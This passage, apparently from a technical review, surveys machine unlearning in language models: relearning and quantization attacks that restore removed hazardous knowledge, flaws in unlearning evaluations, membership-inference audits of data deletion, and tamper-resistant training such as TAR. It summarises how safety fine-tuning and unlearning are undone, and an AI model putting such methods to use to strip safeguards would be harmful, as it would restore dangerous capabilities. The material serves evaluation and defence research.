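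How much knowledge returns also depends on the fine-tuning data. On Qwen2.5-14B, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set itself, and separately on mathematics problems and two language tasks. Forget-set training raised RMU's WMDP accuracy from 32% to 79% and NPO's from 36% to 69%, though part of this could be new learning. The unrelated tasks left RMU at 32% to 36% but raised NPO to between 53% and 70%. The ten retain-set examples that undid RMU in the earlier study were about biology, which may explain why they had more effect than the unrelated tasks. Hu and colleagues had found that related text revives more knowledge than unrelated text does.

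Knowledge can even return without any training. People who run open-weight models on their own computers routinely quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so rounding might wipe out small changes that unlearning made. Fan and colleagues tested this on MUSE Books, a benchmark for removing the content of particular books. After NPO, the model scored 2.10 on the forgotten material, compared with 2.12 when quantized to 8 bits and 30.30 when quantized to 4 bits.

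The effect did not appear with hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, NPO stayed at 28% at all three levels of precision, and RMU went from 27% to 26%. RMU's score on the forgotten books also fell under 4-bit quantization, from 24.44 to 8.16, but its score on the material it should have kept fell from 59.55 to 25.84, which suggests general damage to the model more than better unlearning. Quantization takes little compute, so it is a test worth running on any unlearned open-weight model, but it does not always undo unlearning.

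### Methods built to resist relearning

By 2026 designers were treating relearning as the main test to pass. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from an account of why it works so well. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the model along those few dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that an attacker has reversed after T training steps is about

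1 − exp(−a × v × T),

where v is the variance of the activations along that direction and a is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, which steers the unlearning into the minor ones.

The test was to unlearn a whole forget set, fine-tune the model on 80% of that set, and measure accuracy on the other 20%. MCU worked best when added to two existing techniques, MLP Breaking (which pushes certain activations away from their original values) and CIR (which filters the weight updates). SAM, which can be added instead of MCU, looks for weights at which small changes make little difference. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

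| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after relearning | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

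This is a large improvement on RMU, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. However, much of the gain was already present without MCU, and SAM did better on cybersecurity. The samples are also small. The biology set has 144 questions, so a fifth of it is about 29, and the three-point difference that MCU made there is about one question. MCU's effect also depends on how many directions it removes. When it removed two instead of eight, biology accuracy after relearning was 36.7%, worse than without MCU.

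Xiao and colleagues ran their own adaptive attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. They describe this as a strictly stronger threat model than ordinary relearning, but it brought the MCU model only to 28.7% on cybersecurity, while ordinary relearning had reached 31.6%. As with the white-box attack on thermometer encoding, this suggests that the adaptive attack was far from the best available. All the published figures here come from MCU's designers, who did not test jailbreaks or quantization, and their paper includes no second-party test. For now MCU is at the stage RMU had reached in early 2024, though MCU's designers have tested it harder.

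A broader comparison from September 2026 is less encouraging. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted invented personal details in a model's weights and applied twenty published methods that edit weights. They then ran the model as an agent, a program that reasons in steps and uses tools, and searched for the details in its reasoning, tool calls and final answers. None of the twenty methods demonstrably removed the details. One that trains the model to refuse withstood their attempts at extraction, but they could not verify that the information was gone. The only approach that achieved selective forgetting in their tests corrupts the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The ranking of methods also changed from one base model to another, so a good result on Llama may not hold for a different model.

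### Whether to call it unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No argue that much of the confusion comes from the term "machine unlearning", which they would reserve for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. They describe gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, RMU as obscuring internal representations, and training a model to say "I don't know" as a kind of refusal. They classify WMDP as a test of suppressed capability because it neither specifies which training documents should lose their influence nor compares the result with a retrained model.

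One objection is that refusing to answer may be enough. Yoon and colleagues agree when the only aim is to control what a model says. Another objection is that retraining a frontier model for comparison is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, and should say what the stand-in fails to capture. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use came with a stated guarantee and matching evidence.

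Under their strict definition, a perfectly unlearned model should still know the facts in the forget set if those facts also appear elsewhere in the training data, because a model retrained without the forget set would still know them. That would not satisfy someone worried about biological weapons. A method could therefore meet the privacy ideal while failing the safety aim, or the reverse.

Describing a model as "unlearned" gives someone judging the safeguard very little evidence. As a better test, Yoon and colleagues recommend giving the same harmless fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a model that never saw the data. If the forgotten material returns only in the unlearned model, its influence was still in the weights.

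## Checking that the test did not teach the model the answer

Comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the data also guards against a weakness in relearning tests. Fine-tuning teaches the model, and carefully chosen text placed before a question can too. If an unlearned model answers correctly afterwards, the tester can't tell from the score whether the test recovered old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

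Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the published breaks in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They think current tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is, and they do not defend any unlearning method.

### Learning about authors who do not exist

Feng and colleagues ran one of their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. A model can have information about these authors only if someone has trained it on the benchmark. They prepared ten multiple-choice questions about each author and chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, then tested it on questions about authors that training had not covered. Its accuracy rose significantly.

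Phi-1.5 had no knowledge to recover, so the rise must have come from the fine-tuning. Facts about one invented author are little help in predicting facts about another, but the model could learn patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Some of TOFU's facts are also partly predictable. In one answer, an author born in Tokyo is called Takashi Nakamura to reflect his birthplace, so a model that knows the city can narrow down the name. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily report it as recovered knowledge.

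The paper incorrectly reports that fine-tuning on five retain-set examples brought the RMU model back up to 62.4% on the WMDP biology questions. In the original table by Łucki and colleagues, that figure comes from five forget-set examples, which are more likely to teach something relevant. The error matters little, because ten retain-set examples did almost as well.

### How much a prefix can carry

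Re-teaching is a less obvious worry when the weights stay fixed, as they did when Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% with a prefix, a piece of optimized text placed before each question. But Feng and colleagues point out that the prefix itself can hold information, and they estimate how much. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. For about 1,300 questions and an accuracy of 55%, the answers come to

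1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prefix has 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

On these figures the prefix has just enough room for the recovered answers. In fact it has room to spare, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. If the four options are equally likely, the least information that can produce accuracy a is

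2 − H(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ 3 bits per question,

where H(a) = −a × log₂ a − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a). At 55% this is about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits for the whole test.

But capacity is only an upper bound on what the prefix contains. The search that produced this prefix had little information about the answers to draw on, because Łucki and colleagues fitted the prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits.

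The search also drew on the original model, which still contained the answers. It favored prefixes that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's, which could in principle have leaked information about other questions. A large leak seems unlikely because the search compared the two models only on those six questions, but it remains possible.

Feng and colleagues tried to demonstrate such a transfer. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had largely memorized the test. They then used seven questions to fit a prefix to this copy. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

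The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so a 14-point rise does not prove that unlearning left knowledge behind. The prefix may have carried answers, but it may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, or made it better at multiple-choice questions in general. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to fit another prefix in the same way to a copy of the model that had never seen the test.

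Accuracy also depended on how the answer was given. With a prefix of this kind, it was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A model that had fully regained its knowledge should have done well either way, although RMU's noise may still have garbled its writing.

A fairer test of prompts accounts for their length. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that makes a model write a given answer, and divided the answer's length by the length of that text. A ratio below 1 means the added text is longer than the answer and could contain it. On WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Unlearning made the answers harder to draw out, but for at least half of them the added text was still shorter than the answer. Feng and colleagues regard success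 on this kind of measure as strong evidence that the information is present, so their data give some support to the view that unlearning leaves knowledge behind.

### Guessing from the options

A prefix could also raise the score without containing any answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. A prefix that only made a model favor long options could therefore produce most of the rise that Łucki and colleagues measured.

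O'Brien and colleagues also gave three large models only the four answer options, without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly has a knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, which left 868 that were harder to guess.

The researchers had trained several models from scratch, and for some of them had filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data. The WMDP scores of these filtered models show how well a model can do on the test with little chance to learn the subject.

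| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The filtered models still score about 40% on the full test, so 25% is the wrong floor for judging recovery. In an RMU model, a rise from 30% to 40% might mean only that the noise has gone and the model can read the options again. A return to about 64%, the original Zephyr's score, is much harder to explain this way. (Some of that 64% must have been guesswork to begin with.)

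One remedy is a cloze test, in which the model rates each option separately without seeing the others. This works for 1,076 of the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by altering activations, multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores did not. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, the kind of false recovery that worries Feng and colleagues.

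Other results from the same models count against the objection. Training a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened for hazardous biology, raised its score on the 868 harder questions by only about two points. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breakers on a model that had learned the material. Harmless text did not teach the subject to models that lacked it, so re-teaching is a poor explanation for the knowledge that returned in the other model.

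### Training on some facts and testing on others

Eight months before this objection appeared, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had designed a test to avoid the problem. They start by defining removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer only if

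I( U(θ), Y ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Since nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, Deeb and Roger estimate it from behavior. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and unlearn all of them. They then split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, retrain the model on T and test it on V. Training on T should not teach the facts in V, but it can undo whatever stops the model from stating facts of that kind. In their experiments T had 628 facts and V had 157. They report

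recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format should help both. For Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. This held for three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy by no more than 5% on material the model should keep. One set was a version of WMDP that Deeb and Roger had cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlaps.

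The formula does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 50% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random still gets a recovery rate of about 50%. A model can also use shortcuts on the WMDP questions, such as picking the longest option. The historical dates result is therefore the most convincing, because the options are years close together (1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, for example) and none stands out.

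For a stricter check, Deeb and Roger gave invented people random birth years. They took a model that had never been trained on any of these birth years and retrained it on T. Its accuracy on V was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This confirmed that T taught the model very little about V.

They then taught a model the birthdays and unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would give, so unlearning can pass this test. An early version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays after those two methods as well. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names. Some names appeared more than once, with different birthdays, and replacing the duplicates reversed the result.

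Passing the test does not prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not expose V. Deeb and Roger tested for this kind of failure by deliberately hiding birthdays. They taught the facts to the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to still be there. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test detected the hidden knowledge in this case, though real methods may hide it differently.

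Deeb and Roger also suspect that facts added by a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, benchmarks that fine-tune a model on invented facts, such as TOFU, will tend to overstate how well unlearning works.

### Topic, sentence form and the amount of training

A tester also has to choose the retraining text. Earlier experiments suggested that text on a related topic revives more knowledge, and the BLUR benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) seemed to confirm it. BLUR has retraining text at three levels of relevance, which for Harry Potter are descriptions of the character, passages about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. After gradient ascent, the model's answers overlapped with the original model's by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on the descriptions raised the overlap to 0.49 and on the wizard passages to 0.35,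 while the filler did not change it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this comparison did not separate the effect of topic from the effect of training budget. The three texts differed in length, and the scores came from one full pass through each, so the longer texts produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single score at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the other texts.

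They argue that sentence form matters more. They made a model trained on TOFU unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. In one comparison, the first set restored none of the names within 47 steps, while the second restored 80% of them after 23 steps.

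Yoon and colleagues then gave the same two sets to a model trained without the ten authors, and it never produced any of the names. This control largely answers the objection for their experiment. A model may pick the right option on a TOFU question by spotting a pattern, but it is very unlikely to guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full, so the recovered names must have been in the weights.

Their explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers and left the names largely intact. When they supplied the phrasing, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning made the names much harder to recover. The designers of this remedy tested it themselves, so like any other it needs to be tested by someone else.

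The evidence outside TOFU is more limited. Yoon and colleagues took one passage from the WMDP forget set and replaced its key terms with unrelated words such as "stalactites" and "kayaks", keeping the sentence structure. About 24 steps of retraining on the altered passage restored the unlearned answers almost completely, but the test had only five questions. In a Harry Potter test with ten questions, the text on the right topic had little effect even though it contained answers to five of them, while trivia about other fictional worlds had a strong effect.

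A tester who retrains the model only on related articles may see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone, when differently worded text would have brought it back. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data by topic could likewise miss such text.

### Controls to ask for

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add to the model. They acknowledge that their own ways of measuring this are rough. Someone reading a report of recovered knowledge can ask for more direct checks:

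- Apply the same retraining or prompt to a model that never saw the forget set, or to a smaller stand-in, and subtract any improvement from the claimed recovery.
- Run the test on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge, to confirm that it can detect what it is looking for.
- Score the "longest option" rule and a model that sees only the options. Report results separately for questions that neither can guess, and for answers the model has to write itself.
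- Search the retraining and test sets for duplicates and for facts that give each other away.
- Use several sentence forms, train for the same number of steps on each, and report the whole course of recovery.
- For an optimized prompt, list every question and every model that the search used.

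## Auditing whether a person's data was really deleted

The comparison with a model that never saw the data matters most when someone asks a company to delete their records. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances. The company can remove the records from its database, but this does not change any model it has already trained on them. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 does not specify how to test a model for what remains of deleted records. Ideally, the model should behave as if those records had never been in its training data.

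Exact unlearning guarantees that a person's data no longer influences the model. The simplest form is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's records, which can cost about as much as the original training. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. A cheaper form splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it. This works poorly if the parts are too small to train good models, and it saves little if deletion requests are spread across all the parts.

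Approximate unlearning (also called inexact unlearning) adjusts the existing model instead, with methods such as gradient ascent and NPO. It takes much less compute but usually comes without a guarantee, so the company needs other evidence that it worked. That evidence is often a membership inference test that fails to identify the person's data as training data.

Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on their training data than on new data, so the simplest test labels a record a "member" whenever the model's error on it is below some threshold. If the test can't tell the deleted records from records the model never saw, a company may conclude that the deletion worked, when the test may just be too poor to tell them apart. *SMI* (2026) calls this "illusory forgetting".

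### One rule for all records, or one for each

A population attack applies the same error threshold to every record, although some records are much easier to predict than others. A model will usually label an ordinary photograph of a dog correctly whether or not that photograph was in its training data. It will probably make a large error on a strange or mislabeled photograph unless it has memorized it. A medium-sized error therefore suggests that the strange photograph was in the training data and that the ordinary one was not, but the attack classifies both the same way.

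The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) makes a separate rule for each record. To test a record z, the tester trains many "shadow" models in the same way as the model under test, half of them with z in the training data and half without. For each shadow model, the tester notes the probability p that it gives to z's correct label, and converts it to

φ = log( p / (1 − p) ).

This conversion makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The tester fits one normal curve to the models trained with z, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and another to the models trained without it, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The last step is to measure φ on the model under test and compute

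likelihood ratio = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²),

where N is the height of the normal curve at φ. Suppose the curves have means of 4 and 1, both with a variance of 1, and the model under test gives 3.5. The ratio is about 20, so this value is 20 times as likely if z was in the training data.

For deletion audits, Hayes and colleagues changed the first group of shadow models. In their version, U-LiRA, these models train on z and then unlearn it. If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves are identical and the ratio is always 1, so the tester can only guess.

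U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and has data similar to the training data. Few real attackers would have all of this. But, as with image classifiers, a failed attack is weak evidence that a method works unless the attack was close to the best possible.

### Hidden failures

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They applied each unlearning method to 40 different sets of 200 pictures per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half served as shadow models and half as targets.

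Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best population attack classified membership correctly more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the population attack was correct less than 55% of the time, which looks close to chance, but U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times the population attack's. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so an attack that takes less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods even when it badly understates the leakage.

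The gap was also large for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they wrote themselves, split equally among random strings, invented personal details and false answers. The model memorized all 300. They then tried to make the model unlearn one group at a time. For the personal details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or more.

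On the random strings, by contrast, U-LiRA's accuracy against one unlearning method dropped sharply after two rounds, then climbed back to its original level by the tenth. Unlearning had gone too far, and the model now made far larger errors on the deleted strings than a model that had never seen them would make, which let U-LiRA identify them. Records reach the right stopping point at different times, so it is hard to choose one stopping point for all of them. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the process once it had reached its target, but U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

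Averages can also hide complete failures. Suppose 1,000 people have their records deleted, and an attack does no better than chance on 990 of them but always identifies the other ten. Its average accuracy is

(990 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 50.5%.

An auditor who sees only this figure would probably approve the deletion, although it did nothing for ten people.

For this reason, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, aimed their attack at the records most likely to leak. They report the share of deleted records the attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags 1% of records the model never saw (the false-positive rate). Random guessing would identify 1% of the deleted records. After unlearning by gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% on two sets of images and up to 54% of selected seven-token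 sequences in a language model. These figures measure the risk to vulnerable records, not to a typical person's data. They suggest that U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues ran on randomly chosen pictures, itself underestimated leakage in the worst cases.

### Harm to the records that stay

Deleting some people's records can make other people's easier to identify, even when the deletion is exact. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to find the 5,000 most exposed of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, then removed them and retrained the model. Before the removal, LiRA identified 1.5% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. After it, LiRA identified 0.6% of the remaining 45,000 at the same false-positive rate, compared with the 0.1% expected if the removal had not affected them.

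This probably happens because the most unusual records make slightly less unusual ones look ordinary, so the second group stands out once the first is removed. Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect. The people whose records are most exposed may also be the most likely to ask for deletion.

Approximate methods can also make the retained data less private. In the 2024 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, two leading methods made more than half of the retained pictures easier to identify, and a third method did so for nearly 70%. Many of these methods train the model again on the retained data, which makes it more likely to memorize that data.

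Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that the harm extends to the retained data as a whole. A simple population attack recognized 80% of retained CIFAR-10 pictures as members before deletion, and 91% or 93% after full retraining, depending on which of their tables is used. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures leave out false positives, so the attack may simply have called more pictures members, whether or not they were. The result also fits poorly with the earlier finding that removing random pictures made almost no difference.

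Their other main result is more convincing. An attacker who can query the model both before and after deletion can sort records into deleted, retained and never seen. For a small language model, Pythia-70M, this attack sorted 73.7% of records correctly after exact retraining, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. It did slightly worse after gradient ascent and NPO. Exact deletion changes the model's behavior on the deleted records more, so those records are easier to spot. The attack therefore exposes who asked for deletion, but its success isn't evidence that the deletion failed. The model was badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on its training data and 46% on new data, which makes such attacks easier.

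Retained records matter most when the company has promised those people a specific level of privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect a model, with a number ε setting the limit. In its basic form it implies that, for every attack on every record,

ln( true-positive rate / false-positive rate ) ≤ ε.

In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) checked this limit record by record. LiRA took about 4.8 hours of GPU time per record, so they devised a version that takes about half an hour. With ε = 2, all three unlearning methods they tested made the deleted records safer but pushed some retained records over the limit. In models without the guarantee, a small share of the deleted records became easier to identify after unlearning.

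It is unclear how many retained records broke the guarantee, because the paper sometimes applies the limit ε to the logarithm of the ratio and sometimes to the ratio itself. With ε = 2, limiting the logarithm, which is correct, allows a ratio of up to e², or about 7.4, while limiting the ratio itself allows only 2.

### Why a positive result may be wrong

Strong attacks can also mislead by overstating the privacy risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, et al., 2026) argues that earlier tests made LiRA look more dangerous than it is, partly because they used overfitted models. In a standard CIFAR-10 setup, the average error on new pictures was 71 times the error on the training pictures, and LiRA identified 10.3% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Common measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and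 starting from a pretrained model as well cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 93.6% to 97.0%.

Another problem is the base rate. Most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, while in real life members are usually a small minority of the people someone might ask about. If a share π of the candidates are members, the probability that a positive result is right is

precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ),

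where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take an attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, a positive result is right 98% of the time. If 1% are members, it is right only about 34% of the time, although the attack has not changed.

Real attackers must also set their threshold without knowing which records are members. Jebreel and colleagues set it using only shadow models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%. Precision was 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when a hundredth were. The records that LiRA flagged also varied a good deal between runs.

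These corrections apply mainly to outsiders trying to learn something about a stranger. An auditor working with the company already knows which records it deleted and can set the threshold on the model itself. When an outsider's test has low precision, a single positive result is weak evidence that the company kept a particular person's data, though the records may still have left a trace in the model.

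### Language models often pass with nothing deleted

For large language models, a more basic difficulty is that membership inference often barely works. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights to run LiRA properly. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. When they matched the amount of training data to each model's size, as developers typically do, and the model read it once, AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. One model that read only about a seventh of the matched amount reached 0.753. Changing the order of the training data could flip many of the attack's guesses about individual records.

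A failed attack is evidence of deletion only if the same attack succeeded before the unlearning. If the strongest known attack already did little better than chance, a company could apply an unlearning method that does nothing, run the attack and report a result near chance. Attacks that need less computation, which are the only practical option for the largest models, often do no better than guessing.

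Data is easier to detect when a model has trained on it repeatedly. For one of these models, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass through its data to 0.797 after the tenth. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, which helps explain why U-LiRA worked so well on PaLM 2. Auditors can therefore learn more about records used in fine-tuning than about a web page that appeared once in the model's original training data.

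Membership inference is also a poor way to predict whether a model will repeat a record. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Gulati and Wunder show the need to check whether a deletion test scores near chance on models trained without the deleted records. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on sets of 1,000 records, then retrained them without 200 of those records. A valid test should not detect the 200 records in the retrained models, so Gulati and Wunder required an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. With scientific abstracts, AUC was about 0.47 for both models. With book excerpts, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so the test rejected models from which the records were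 certainly absent.

The deleted excerpts and the "unseen" ones came from different groups of books, and the test partly measured that difference. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted excerpts with unused ones from the same group, AUC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They tried this only after the test had failed, and on only one of the two models, but it shows how an audit can go wrong before anyone tries to delete anything.

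They then judged three approximate methods on the abstracts, using Llama. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions at once:

- The AUC for membership had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The error on the deleted records had to rise at least half as much as it does with retraining, while the error on retained records moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10% on retained or new text.

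No tested setting of any method passed. Four of the seven gradient-ascent strengths brought the average AUC into the right range, but they raised perplexity on retained text by factors between 13 and 49 million. An audit using only a membership test would have counted these ruined models as successful deletions.

The study is small, with three runs per setting, and its AUC is still an average, which can hide a few exposed records. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, an attack that ranked the ten exposed records above everything else would have an AUC of 0.505, low enough to pass the test. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their test does not replace stronger attacks on individual records.

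### What an audit can certify

A successful attack sets a minimum on how much the model leaks. If an attack identifies 5% of deleted records with a 0.1% false positive rate, the formula for differential privacy gives ε of at least ln 50, or about 3.9, apart from sampling error. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to find such minimums for unlearning, where ε limits the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. Methods with a mathematical proof had very small minimums, while those without one regularly had minimums in the tens or higher. Even ε = 10 allows some outcomes to be 22,000 times as likely with one model as with the other.

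A low minimum doesn't guarantee that the data was deleted, because a better attack might raise it. Only a proof, or retraining the model without the records, can set a maximum.

People outside the company also cannot see whether it did anything at all. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes an extra training step that makes deleted records stand out when an auditor compares the old model with the new one, and hides this signal from ordinary users. The signal could show that the company had processed a request, but it cannot prove that the records' influence has gone, because the extra step creates it. A change between versions proves even less. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, a routine update on 200 new abstracts, which deleted nothing, moved the error on the records in question by 13% as much as real deletion did.

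An auditor with access to the company's data and training code can support a limited claim, for example that a named attack identified a certain share of the deleted records before deletion and now identifies no more of them than it does in models retrained without them. The auditor should report results for individual records, including those that were not deleted. The claim applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and later deletions can make it outdated by exposing records that were safe at the time.

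## Testing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

An auditor can know which version of a hosted model people are using, but not which versions of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them and the developer cannot recall them. A company can restrict access, watch for misuse, and screen inputs and outputs while a model runs on its own servers, but users who run the model on their own computers can switch off all these safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them.

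The only protection left to the developer is what is built into the weights, and ordinary refusal training is easy to undo. Mantas Mazeika, who built the TAR safeguard with Tamirisa and colleagues, recalled in an October 2024 talk that people removed Llama 2's safeguards with a few steps of fine-tuning, he thought within a week of its release. He did not conclude that developers should keep all weights private. Open weights spread the benefits of AI and let outsiders do safety research, but they also give terrorist groups access to the model. Researchers work on tamper resistance hoping to keep the benefits without that risk.

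### How TAR trains against simulated attackers

TAR stands for Tampering Attack Resistance. It adapts adversarial training, the method that held up best for image classifiers, by simulating attacks on the weights instead of on the input. Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge they use an unlearning method similar to RMU. They then repeat the following steps 750 times:

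1. Copy the current weights and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would have made the attack less successful.
4. Make that change, combined with one that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The simulated fine-tuning is the "inner loop", and the repeated adjustment of the original weights is the "outer loop". Together they search for weights θ that minimize

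4 × (average over simulated attacks a of L_TR(a(θ))) + L_retain(θ).

Here a(θ) is the weights after attack a, and L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed. L_retain combines the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text with the distance its activations have moved since the first safeguard. Tracing how each original weight affects the result through 64 steps of training would take too much computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

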